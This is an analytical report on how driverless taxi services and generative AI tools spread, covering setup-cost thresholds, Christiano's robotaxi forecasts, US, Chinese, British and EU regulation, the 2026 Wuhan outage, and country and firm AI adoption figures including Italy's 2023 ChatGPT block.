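If the company cuts the setup cost by 20% each year, the number of cities worth opening rises by 25% each year and takes more than 13 years to go from 10 to 200. If a new system instead cuts the cost from $20 million to $1 million in a single year, the number rises from 10 to 200 in that year.

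The number of cities worth opening in can jump without a sudden advance in the technology. Suppose the cost of opening in a city starts at $20 million and falls by $2 million a year. The first cut makes one more city worth opening in. The ninth, from $4 million to $2 million, adds 50, because a service in many small cities is worth between $2 million and $4 million.

The burst looks much smaller in the last column of the table. When the number of cities rises from 10 to 200, their combined worth only doubles, because the best markets were already open. If rides are proportional to worth, the number of rides would also only double, even as driverless taxis spread across the country. For total use to jump by more than that, something would have to change in the large cities too, such as a much lower fare.

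Suppose mapping accounts for $4 million of the $20 million setup cost. A system that needs no map lowers that cost to $16 million, which raises the number of cities worth opening from 10 to 12. If mapping and its validation account for $19 million, the same system lowers the cost to $1 million and makes 190 more cities worth opening.

The setup cost per city might also fall as the company gains experience. If it halved each time the number of cities doubled, it would be $10 million at 20 cities and $5 million at 40, and the next city would roughly break even each time. If it fell any faster, each launch would make the next one profitable, and the company could work through the whole list. The company would stop at about ten cities if the cost fell more slowly, and wait for some other saving.

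In practice, companies don't open in cities in order of size. New York, the largest American city, is still closed to driverless taxis because of its laws, and a snowy city may cost more to prepare than a dry one. Competition also makes a city worth less to each company. Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026, a month before Waymo arrived and four months before Motional removed its drivers. Each company had to pay its own setup costs.

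### A bet on ten cities

In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that people would be able to use self-driving ride services in ten American cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed that he made similar bets about a dozen times. That April he put the probability at 60%, but by 2018 his estimate had fallen below 50%.

Christiano lost. In July 2023 he thought only Phoenix might clearly qualify, and that it had done so only in 2022. Looking back, he thought 30% to 40% would have been a better estimate on the evidence he had in 2016, but that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. One lesson he drew was that the gap between a system that drives pretty well and one good enough to use is larger than it looks from outside.

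He then made a new forecast with a more precise definition. His median was two and a half years, or about January 2026, for ten of the fifty largest American cities to have a self-driving car that the public could hail. He was also willing to bet at even odds that it would happen by July 2028.

Waymo's ten areas of 24 February 2026 fall one city short of that definition, because Orlando is not among the fifty largest cities. If riders who need an invitation count as members of the public, Nashville became the tenth city in April, about three months after his median date. If anyone must be able to hail a car, the tenth city came on 14 October, when San Antonio and San Diego opened fully, between eight and nine months after his median. San José is also among the fifty largest, and counting it separately from San Francisco would make both dates earlier.

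Either way, the second forecast was good, and he would have won the bet on July 2028 with well over a year to spare. About six years passed between his first bet and the first city that qualified in his view, but only about four more passed before ten cities qualified. His first forecast was wrong mainly because the technology took so long to become good enough in even one city.

Some of Christiano's bets set a stricter condition, requiring the service to cover more than half of the commutes in each city. A city's score is the share of days on which the weather lets the cars run, multiplied by the share of commuters' start and end points that lie inside the service area. A city with 80% on the first measure and 60% on the second scores 48% and fails. His median date for ten cities meeting this condition was about January 2027.

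That forecast looks too early. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) notes that the service covers only part of each city where it operates. In October 2026 it covered 24 square miles of Las Vegas, and even the largest of the first Texas zones, at 60 square miles, would cover less than a tenth of Houston. Commuters' destinations are concentrated in business districts, so a small zone can be more useful than its area suggests, but most people's homes are still outside it.

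## How does legal permission for driverless cars spread, and how is it lost?

Even if preparing a new city cost almost nothing, a company would need legal permission to run cars there without drivers. In the United States, that permission has spread state by state, and some places have refused it even though the cars did well in tests. Cities in China also issue permits, but in 2026 the national government stopped new ones across the country after a failure in one city.

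### Who decides in the United States

Traditionally, the federal government sets vehicle safety standards, states license drivers and local governments regulate street use, as Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* explains. Driverless cars blur these roles because the software is part of the vehicle and also does the driver's job. A rule that cars must obey a police officer's hand signals could be a vehicle standard, a condition of a driving licence or a traffic rule.

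Federal standards mainly affect a car's design. Waymo's Jaguars have a steering wheel and pedals, so they can meet standards written for human drivers. A car built without those controls needs an exemption or a new standard. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reported that in June 2026 the Department of Transportation proposed to stop requiring brake pedals in highly automated cars. The next month, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the government was also working on requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road. Neither change would let a company carry passengers without a human driver in a state that requires one.

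States decide whether a car may drive with nobody at the wheel, and on what terms. California requires at least $5 million of liability insurance, while Texas requires only what any car needs, according to *Highly automated vehicles* (2026), a table of state laws from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

Local governments may add their own conditions. Axios reports that a bill before the city council in Washington, D.C., would cap the number of driverless taxis and charge operators 15 cents a mile to discourage them from letting empty cars circle. The president of the local Teamsters, the union that represents many American drivers, opposed the bill anyway. Conditions can also favour one company over another. A bill in New Jersey would require cameras plus at least two other sensors, which would shut out Tesla's camera-only taxis.

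### Counting the states

The IIHS table gives the position in July 2026.

| What state law allows | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | 26 | Alabama, Arizona, Arkansas, California, Colorado, Florida, Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Kentucky, Michigan, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska, Nevada, New Hampshire, New Mexico, North Carolina, North Dakota, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, South Dakota, Tennessee, Texas, Utah, West Virginia |
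| Special vehicles only | 2 | Louisiana (commercial vehicles such as trucks), Virginia (crash-cushion trucks at roadworks) |
| Testing only | 8 | Hawaii, Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts, New York, Ohio, Vermont, Washington |
| No specific law | 14 | Alaska, Connecticut, Delaware, Idaho, Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota, Missouri, New Jersey, Oregon, Rhode Island, South Carolina, Wisconsin, Wyoming |

Published counts differ, mostly because they measure different things. MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands* also gave 26 states in April, and Axios' *Why Waymo could face roadblocks* put it at about half the country. The Next Web gave 18 without listing them, and may have left out states that attach conditions. Arkansas requires a licensed driver in the car for the first six months, and Kansas usually does for the first twelve. The laws of Colorado and Montana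 don't address whether one is needed. Without those four states the count is 22, and a slightly stricter definition could lower it to 18.

Smith (2026), an analyst for Connecticut's legislature, counted 38 states whose laws address liability cover for testing or operating automated vehicles. Many of those states allow only testing.

The 14 states with no specific law are the hardest to classify. Driverless cars could be legal there, because nothing forbids them, or illegal, because ordinary traffic law was written for cars with drivers. Vital City's *Where's Waymo?* lists New Jersey among the states that require a human safety operator, whereas IIHS lists it as having no law. A company that launches in such a state risks a court case or a restrictive new law. Minneapolis and Portland, both in states with no specific law, are already trying to write their own rules for cars that companies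 are testing on their streets.

About 59% of Americans lived in the 26 permissive states at the 2020 census. A company could not serve all of them immediately, since Pennsylvania is one of the 26 and Waymo still lacks that state's permission to remove its safety drivers. But most Americans no longer face the main legal barrier, so any later jump from legalisation could add only the remaining 41% or so.

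### New York and the stalled bills

In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed letting companies apply to run driverless taxi pilots anywhere in the state except New York City. Driver groups, transit workers and state legislators objected, and her office confirmed on 19 February that she had dropped the plan, according to Bloomberg's *New York's Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026).

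Six weeks later, on 31 March, the city let Waymo's test permit expire. The previous mayor had approved it in August 2025, but his successor, Zohran Mamdani, had once joined taxi workers on a hunger strike. Renewal would have let Waymo keep testing, but state law would still have required a person behind the wheel. To carry passengers in driverless cars in New York City, Waymo therefore needs the state to change its law and the city to drop its opposition.

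New York's taxi drivers had recently lost out to technology companies. A New York taxi medallion, the licence that lets a cab pick up passengers on the street, was once worth more than $1 million, according to The Next Web. After Uber and Lyft arrived, the price fell below $200,000. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which has about 28,000 drivers, has fought driverless taxis as a threat to workers' rights. Waymo has spent at least $1.8 million since 2019 lobbying state officials.

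Similar campaigns succeeded elsewhere. Together, Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) and Axios report that bills on driverless vehicles stalled or failed in Illinois, Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, New York, Oregon, Virginia and Washington. Groups tied to the Teamsters and to the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, had opposed the bills over jobs, road safety and local control.

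Most bills in any legislature fail, so the eight failures don't prove that unions decided the outcome. A failed bill also doesn't ban driverless cars, and in Illinois, Minnesota, Missouri and Oregon it leaves the law as unclear as before.

Axios reports that city leaders in Boston and Seattle have proposed ordinances to ban driverless cars, but Vital City describes Seattle as already having one. State law in both places allows only testing, so a local ban would matter most if the state later legalised commercial service.

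Better software may do little to reduce this opposition. In research from the University of California, San Diego, reported by Axios, people worried more about lost jobs than about safety, and 85% said driverless cars would put ride-hailing and delivery drivers out of work. Making the cars safer would not protect those jobs, which would be at greater risk if the cars also became cheaper. As a compromise, Uber is lobbying for a law requiring ride-hailing networks to include both human drivers and driverless cars. That might win over some drivers, but it would also keep driverless cars from being used as widely as the technology allows.

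Safety still matters to some opponents. The Next Web reports that *New York Magazine* argued independent proof of safety could change the Mamdani administration's mind. The clean record of Waymo's eight supervised cars in New York can't provide that proof, and the company's record elsewhere includes a recall after its cars drove into highway construction zones 13 times.

### Do states copy each other?

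Political scientists have studied for decades how laws spread between American states. Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry set out the standard method in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (1990). They took every state in every year until it adopted a lottery, and estimated its chance of adopting in that particular year. In simplified form,

Pr(state *i* adopts in year *t*) = Φ(*a* + *bN* + *cX*)

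Here *N* is the number of neighbouring states that already have the law, and *X* is the state's own circumstances, such as its finances. Φ turns the total into a probability, and a positive *b* means that neighbours' adoption of the law makes a state more likely to adopt it too.

As an invented example, suppose *a* is −2, *b* is 0.3 and *X* is zero. A state with no adopting neighbours has a 2% chance of passing the law in a given year and about a 21% chance over ten years. With three adopting neighbours, those chances rise to 14% and about 77%.

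Berry and Berry found that states were more likely to adopt a lottery when more of their neighbours had one. Conditions inside the state, including weak public finances and the timing of elections, also had an effect. Neighbours matter for lotteries partly because people drive across the border to buy tickets, and the home state loses the revenue. Driverless taxis in one state take few customers from taxi drivers in another, so the pressure to match a neighbour should be weaker. It may be stronger for driverless trucks, which are most useful on long routes that cross state lines.

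The IIHS table gives no adoption dates, so it can't support a full analysis of this kind, but it can show roughly whether permissive states tend to border each other. The 48 contiguous states share 105 borders. On 58 of them, either both states allow commercial driverless cars or neither does. If the 26 permissive states were scattered at random, about 52 borders would match in this way, and a difference of six could easily be chance. Michigan and New Hampshire allow driverless service although none of their neighbours does.

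A state's politics are a much better guide to its driverless-car law than its neighbours are. Of the 31 states that voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 22 allow commercial driverless cars. Only four of the 19 that voted for Kamala Harris do: California, Colorado, New Hampshire and New Mexico. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance. But it may reflect other differences between the states, such as the strength of unions or the number of taxi drivers, and many of the laws were passed before the 2024 election.

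Permissions are therefore not independent, but similar states can still act at different times. The count was 26 in both April and July, which fits a year of stalled bills. The remaining states could act closer together if something they share changed. The same national unions opposed bills in many of them, so a settlement with those unions, perhaps one that protected drivers' incomes, might allow several legislatures to act within a year or two.

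### A federal law as a shared trigger

Congress could open many states to driverless cars at once. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would set national safety standards, override state laws on driverless vehicles and allow cars without manual controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). The Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles* adds that the bill would override state and local rules that amount to full or partial prohibitions. New York's requirement for a driver would probably be one of those rules.

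The bill passed its first vote, in a House subcommittee on 10 February 2026, by 12 to 11, with every Democrat opposed to overriding the states so soon (Legis1, *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*). Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted no, but predicted that the parties would eventually agree on a law (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). Earlier versions had failed in 2017 and 2021.

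The full House Energy and Commerce Committee approved 16 bills on 21 May, but the SELF DRIVE Act was not one of them (*E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House*, 2026). The bill had still not advanced by late November, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch. Democrats, who opposed it in subcommittee, won control of the House in that month's elections and will soon decide which bills come to a vote.

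Driverless trucks have wider support. On 22 May another House committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill that contains the first federal framework for driverless trucks. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, explain that federal law already overrides state laws on truck safety, and the bill confirms that this override applies to driverless trucks. The bill would still require a person on board when a truck carries hazardous materials or a bus carries mainly children.

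The bill would give the transport department two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show that a truck drives at least as safely as a person. Even a single national law can therefore take effect long after the vote, which gives companies time to prepare and workers time to respond. The bill is still pending. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the committee next year, has said members won't start from scratch, despite a petition to abandon the bill.

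If Congress passed a law like the SELF DRIVE Act, the law would go further than the Supreme Court's ruling on sports betting, because it would remove the state bans themselves. It would affect up to 24 states, which have about 41% of the population and include New York City and Chicago. The number of places where driverless taxis are legal would jump, but the number of rides would rise more slowly, because companies would still have to set up in each city.

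### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis stopped in the streets of Wuhan, in central China. They belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu. Some stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). The police said a system failure was the likely cause and reported no injuries.

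Baidu stopped taking bookings throughout Wuhan the next day. The city was its largest fully driverless area in China, covering 3,000 square kilometres, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

In April China's authorities suspended new permits for highly automated vehicles and told local governments to tighten their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). Companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new pilots or enter new cities. The freeze also applied to Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, even though their cars had not stopped in Wuhan. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not immediately confirm the account (*China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026).

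Some cities began issuing permits again after an industry-wide review ended in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), which also relies on unnamed sources. One of the first permits went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Shenzhen had just revised its rules to clear the way for driverless taxis across the city, as Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026) describes. By late October, the electric car maker Xpeng had a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, the last major test before full commercial approval, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

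In Wuhan, residents saw Baidu's cars again from early July, some with safety drivers. By early August people could book rides in three districts. FintecDaily describes a partial restart on simpler suburban roads. Riders in one district completed trips, while those in another waited a long time without getting a car. By early September Baidu still hadn't published the cause of the failure or what it had changed.

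Wuhan lost its driverless car service overnight, and only part of it had returned four months later. Permission may often be quicker to lose than to gain, because an official can order a halt before anyone understands what went wrong, but somebody has to vouch for the repair before service can resume.

A single failure can also affect many driverless cars at once, because the cars in a fleet share software and often a connection to the same central system, while human drivers make their mistakes separately. An industry source quoted by FintecDaily thought the Wuhan cars had probably stopped as a precaution after detecting a problem. That precaution is sensible for one car, but it blocks the roads when a hundred cars stop together.

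San Francisco had a similar failure in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic signals. Waymo's fleet of 800 to 1,000 cars blocked roads and got in the way of emergency vehicles, Gioino reports. The head of the city's emergency department complained that its staff had to move the cars. Waymo updated its software, and no national suspension followed.

The difference fits how the two countries divide authority, though two incidents can't establish a rule. Chinese cities issue permits, but the national government can stop them all. An American state can close only its own roads, although its decision sometimes affects other states, as when Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere after California's ban in November. A federal law that opened every state to driverless cars could also give federal regulators more responsibility for closing roads to them.

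China is making its rules more uniform. In August it released a mandatory national safety standard for automated driving, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). If cities begin to accept cars that meet the standard, without requiring further tests of their own, approvals could spread from city to city much faster.

### Britain and the European Union

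Britain has a national law on self-driving vehicles, but local authorities can still refuse taxi-like services. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it meets a safety standard based on careful and competent human drivers. The company behind the vehicle, rather than a person merely sitting in it, is responsible for its driving mistakes. A service that resembles a taxi also needs consent from the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London.

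When ministers announced early pilots in June 2025, they expected to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. Baidu began road tests in London with Uber and Lyft in July 2026, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026), and plans to offer public rides in 2027. If several companies have finished testing when the Act takes full effect, London could go from pilots to competing services quite suddenly. The rest of the country would probably follow more slowly, one city at a time.

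In the European Union, one decision could in principle open 27 countries to a new model. Under a system called type approval, a manufacturer takes the model to the vehicle authority of any member country. Approval there normally allows it to sell the model throughout the Union, because each country recognises the others' tests.

Driverless cars fit this system only partly. In 2022 the EU created a type approval for fully automated vehicles but limited it to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. National traffic law still determines whether and where approved cars may drive themselves. Germany, for example, has required approval of each operating area since 2021, so a driverless taxi approved in the Netherlands or France would still need approval for its operating area in Munich.

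Recognition is also less automatic for technology that existing EU rules don't cover. A member country can grant a provisional approval, but it is valid only in that country and in any others that individually choose to accept it. It becomes valid across the Union only if the European Commission authorises it after a vote by representatives of the member countries.

Tesla sought approval for its supervised driving software from the Dutch vehicle authority, relying on an EU exemption for the features that existing rules don't cover. Under the exemption, a Dutch approval applies first in the Netherlands and then in each other country whose government agrees, until the European Commission acts for all of them. Permission can therefore look as if it spreads gradually from country to country and then jumps when the Commission acts. The approval covers only driver assistance, with a person still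 responsible at the wheel, and does not permit driverless taxis.

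## How evenly is AI that needs no local setup spreading?

Chatbots and coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, avoid most of the obstacles that slow driverless taxis. They need no local maps or depots, and in most countries their makers need no permit unless the products do licensed work such as medicine. They became available almost everywhere at once, but more than four in five people of working age still don't use them, and use varies enormously between countries and industries. This suggests that setup costs and laws are not the main things holding AI back.

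### Counting users by country

The broadest international figures come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which covers 147 economies. Microsoft takes anonymous usage data from its own products and adjusts it for the devices and operating systems people use in each country and for how many people are online.

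The table's 2025 figures come from Microsoft (2026), its early 2026 figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and its second-quarter figures from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). "Global North" and "Global South" roughly mean richer and poorer countries.

| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
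|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap between the North and the South as widening, and it is in percentage points, but use has grown at nearly the same proportional rate in both. The South's lag also looks modest compared with lags for earlier technologies, which often ran to decades. If the South keeps adding 0.8 points a quarter, it will reach the North's early 2025 level in about mid-2028, a little over three years later.

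Misra and colleagues found that use correlates strongly with GDP, but there are large exceptions. The United States, where most of the leading chatbots come from, ranked only 21st in the second quarter of 2026, with usage at 33.0%. France, Ireland and Norway were all close to 50%. The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%, according to RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026).

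These estimates are least certain where Microsoft has little data of its own. Coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

### Counting conversations by country

To measure use of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) divides each country's share of Claude conversations by its share of the working-age population. A country with 2% of the conversations and 1% of the working-age population scores 2.

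In August 2025 Israel scored 7 on the index and Singapore 4.57, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. The average working-age person in Singapore thus used Claude about 17 times as much as the average one in India. That gap is much wider than any in Microsoft's regional averages, partly because the index compares individual countries and counts every conversation. The index also covers only one company's product, and many Indians who don't use Claude may use ChatGPT.

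The gap between countries has grown slightly on this measure too. Anthropic (2026) found in its March report that the 20 countries with the heaviest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use in February 2026, up from 45%.

Among American states, by contrast, use has become more even. The five states with the heaviest use per person accounted for 30% of population-adjusted use in August 2025 and 24% six months later. At that pace, all states would reach roughly equal use per person in five to nine years, although Anthropic had earlier estimated two to five. The states share a language and have fairly similar incomes and internet access, so it makes sense that they would converge sooner than countries.

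Some of the growth in the gap between countries may come from how Anthropic counts use. Appel and colleagues could break down by country only the conversations on Claude.ai, the chat product, and programmers have been moving from it to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Coding made up over half of Claude use in India but about a third worldwide, so if the later country figures also cover only Claude.ai, this move would reduce measured use in India more than in most places.

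Anthropic concluded in January 2026 that GDP per person explains the differences in AI use between countries well. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) disputes both that claim and news coverage suggesting that AI would therefore deepen inequality. Income is clearly related to use, but a correlation can't separate the effect of money from the effects of what tends to come with it, such as office jobs, education and good internet connections.

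Many people cannot use AI because they lack electricity or an internet connection. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimated that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI. Networks and power lines are therefore a local setup cost for chatbots, but governments and telephone companies pay it, and in rich countries they paid most of it years ago.

If those four billion include about half of all people of working age, then the 18.8% who use AI are nearly two fifths of those who could use it. Use among people with access may therefore be closer to levelling off than the world figure suggests. Much of the remaining growth in users would have to wait for infrastructure, which tends to arrive one district at a time.

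### Firms and the question they answer

American businesses face few legal barriers to using a chatbot for ordinary office work, but only 19.8% told the US Census Bureau in late April 2026 that they had used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. 23.0% expected to be using it within six months, according to figures cited in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026).

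Six months earlier, the figure had been 10%, but the two numbers are not directly comparable because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025. Until then, it asked whether a firm used AI in "the production of goods and services". A bakery that used a chatbot only to write its advertisements could reasonably answer no. The Bureau now asks about "any business function", so the same bakery should answer yes. The new wording may therefore explain some of the apparent doubling, which coincided with the arrival of more capable agents.

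On the old question, AI use had risen by 4 percentage points in the year to October 2025, up from 2.3 points the year before. At that rate, real growth would explain about 2 points of the 9.8-point jump. Firms expected faster growth. In October, 14% expected to be using AI in production within six months. Even if they were right, the new wording would account for more than half of the apparent jump.

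AI use also varies widely by firm size and industry. In late March, 35.3% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, as did 45% of firms in information services, which includes software companies and had the highest rate of any broad industry. The survey counts each firm once, regardless of size, so the share of firms using AI can differ greatly from the share of workers they employ. For example, if an economy had nine firms of 10 people and one of 910, and only the largest used AI, 10% of firms would use AI but 91% of workers would be employed by one that does.

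Yu and colleagues looked for deeper use among the S&P 500, roughly the 500 largest companies on the American stock market. They took the passages about AI from each company's annual report to regulators, where the law forbids materially false statements. A language model scored each company from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI is central to its strategy and embedded across its operations).

The share of the companies scoring 4 or 5 rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025, including 11% that scored 5. Another 18% showed no sign of using AI.

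Only 76 companies in the index were technology companies, but they made up two thirds of those with the top score. By rough arithmetic, about half of technology companies had AI deeply embedded in their business, compared with about 4% of the rest. Adoption outside technology was speeding up, but slowly.

This probably exaggerates the technology companies' lead in using AI. The sector includes chipmakers and software firms that sell AI, and a company can score highly because AI brings in revenue, even if its own staff work much as before. A retailer that uses AI heavily in its warehouses may not think it worth mentioning to shareholders. Still, software companies have good reasons to adopt AI first, because their work is already digital and they employ people who can adapt the tools. Many other firms have scattered or outdated records, and Appel and colleagues suggest that some will need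 costly work on their data before they can give AI the information that complicated jobs require.

Because none of these obstacles is a ban that could end on a particular day, the difference between industries supports the view that AI spread gradually through ordinary office work, at least up to 2025.

### One use and a reorganised job

Published figures for AI use in the United States differ by a factor of four, mostly because they measure different things. In a 2025 Gallup poll cited by Appel and colleagues, 40% of employees said they used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023.

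| What counts as use | Who is counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any use at work, 2025 | US employees | 40% |
| Any use in the second quarter of 2026 | US residents aged 15 to 64 | 33.0% |
| Use in any business function in the past two weeks, April 2026 | US firms | 19.8% |
| Use in producing goods or services in the past two weeks, October 2025 | US firms | 10% |
| AI deeply embedded in the business, 2025 | S&P 500 companies | 11% |

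All five could be accurate. An employee may paste an awkward email into a chatbot once a month without the firm knowing. That person counts as a user in the first two rows but may not be counted in the other three.

Making a tool easy to reach doesn't guarantee that people will use it. Microsoft has built its assistant, Copilot, into Windows and its Office programs, but fewer than 4.5% of its commercial Microsoft 365 customers pay for it, and far fewer use it weekly, according to Vivek (2026), in *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it*. Some of the others may prefer a rival product, so the figure is a better measure of Copilot's uptake than of AI's overall.

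People who use AI get very different amounts out of it. OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) reports that a typical power user uses about seven times as much of the models' advanced "thinking capabilities" as a typical user, and that among more than 70 countries with heavy ChatGPT use, some use three times as much of these capabilities per person as others. OpenAI's "capability overhang" is close to what this report calls the deployment gap. The company was promoting its services to governments, so it had an interest in making the overhang look large.

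The employees of AI companies may be the most advanced users. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, surveyed Anthropic's staff and American adults about tasks that suit AI. Among Anthropic staff, 59% said that such a task takes them a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. The staff probably program more than most people and may have models that the public can't use, but some of the difference could come from habits and working methods that other firms have yet to develop.

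Learning those habits seems to take months. Anthropic's March report found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, or 4 points after adjusting for differences in task, model, country and other factors. This comparison overstates the benefit of experience, since people who found Claude useless had presumably left. Claude also judged which conversations had succeeded. But if even part of the effect is real, the benefits of AI will keep growing for some time after the number of users levels off.

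### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's temporary loss of ChatGPT in 2023 offers a more direct test of how much a legal barrier matters. On 31 March, Italy's data protection authority announced an order against OpenAI, objecting that the company had no legal basis for training its models on people's personal data and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy, then reopened it on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

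*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied the block by comparing the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, more Italians looked for ways round the block, according to data on Google searches and on traffic through Tor, a network that hides where its users are.

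Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used a larger sample of more than 36,000 programmers. It found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code after they lost ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The widely repeated figure of a 50% drop is therefore a poor guide to how much Italian programmers depended on ChatGPT.

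The workarounds matter more for the threshold view, because a barrier that people can get round in a few days builds up little unmet demand to release when it is removed. Italy's ban also lasted only four weeks, which was too short for ChatGPT to improve greatly. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what would follow a ban that lasted years and that people obeyed.

Companies would find it harder than individuals to evade a block. A programmer can disguise a laptop's location, but a bank has contracts, auditors and regulators, so it is unlikely to run its customer service this way. In 2023 most people used ChatGPT by typing questions into a web page. A similar block today could stop agents that a firm has built into its daily operations, so both the initial loss and the later recovery might be larger.

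AI companies have also held products back from whole regions. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the European Union in July 2023, about four months after the United States and Britain. Anthropic brought Claude to the EU in May 2024, about ten months after its public launch in those two countries. These delays had no obvious effect on the total number of users. France and Ireland are now well ahead of the United States on Microsoft's measure, probably in part because ChatGPT was available there throughout.

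People can use rival products when several leading ones are unavailable, so blocking one product creates a large deployment gap only if the remaining ones are much worse. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in China, where the Chinese company DeepSeek has 89% of the market, according to The Decoder's account of Microsoft's research. Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on DeepSeek's own chatbot in January 2025, but Italians could still use ChatGPT and other chatbots.

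### Did better agents bend the curves?

AI agents became much more capable in late 2025 and 2026, and most people could use them without any change in the law. If better models alone could produce a jump in the number of users, it should have appeared in these figures.

Microsoft's figure for the share of the world's working-age population using AI has started rising faster. Measured from the middle of each reporting period, it rose by about 0.2 percentage points a month during 2025 and by about 0.33 a month from then until the second quarter of 2026. The real acceleration may have been greater, because Microsoft switched from half-yearly to quarterly figures, which gives people less time to count as users. Even the faster rate is only about 4 points a year, and at that pace the share would take 20 years to go from 10% to 90%.

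The variety of work people give Claude didn't jump either. By November 2025, Anthropic had seen people use Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of occupations. Three months later, after the release of two stronger models, that share had barely changed.

Intensity of use has changed more quickly, especially in programming. dig.watch's *Worldwide AI adoption surges, new report shows* cites Microsoft's estimate that programmers worldwide sent 78% more batches of code changes to shared projects than a year earlier. Some of those batches may be small or poor, since an agent can produce so many. According to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in October 2026 that customers' use of credits for GitHub's agents had more than doubled. GitHub had only recently begun charging by use, which may have exaggerated the growth.

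As with payment cards, counting users misses almost all of the growth in how much each person uses AI. If the share of people using AI rises from 18% to 19% while each user gives it twice as much work, total use more than doubles.

Counting messages can be even more misleading. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) compared how people produce blog posts and articles with Claude. The median conversation in its chat and office products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human instruction. Someone who switches from those products to Claude Code hands over more of the work and sends far fewer messages. Anthropic acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI.

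A jump in use caused by a better model should look different from one caused by the end of a ban. A new model usually reaches most countries at about the same time, so use should rise in all of them, especially for the tasks or languages it handles better. When a ban ends in one country, use should rise there and follow its previous trend elsewhere.

By this test, the recent changes came mostly from better products. Anthropic gave Claude web search in March 2025, and by August the share of conversations that involved searching databases and similar sources had risen from 0.03% to 0.49%, with no change in the law.

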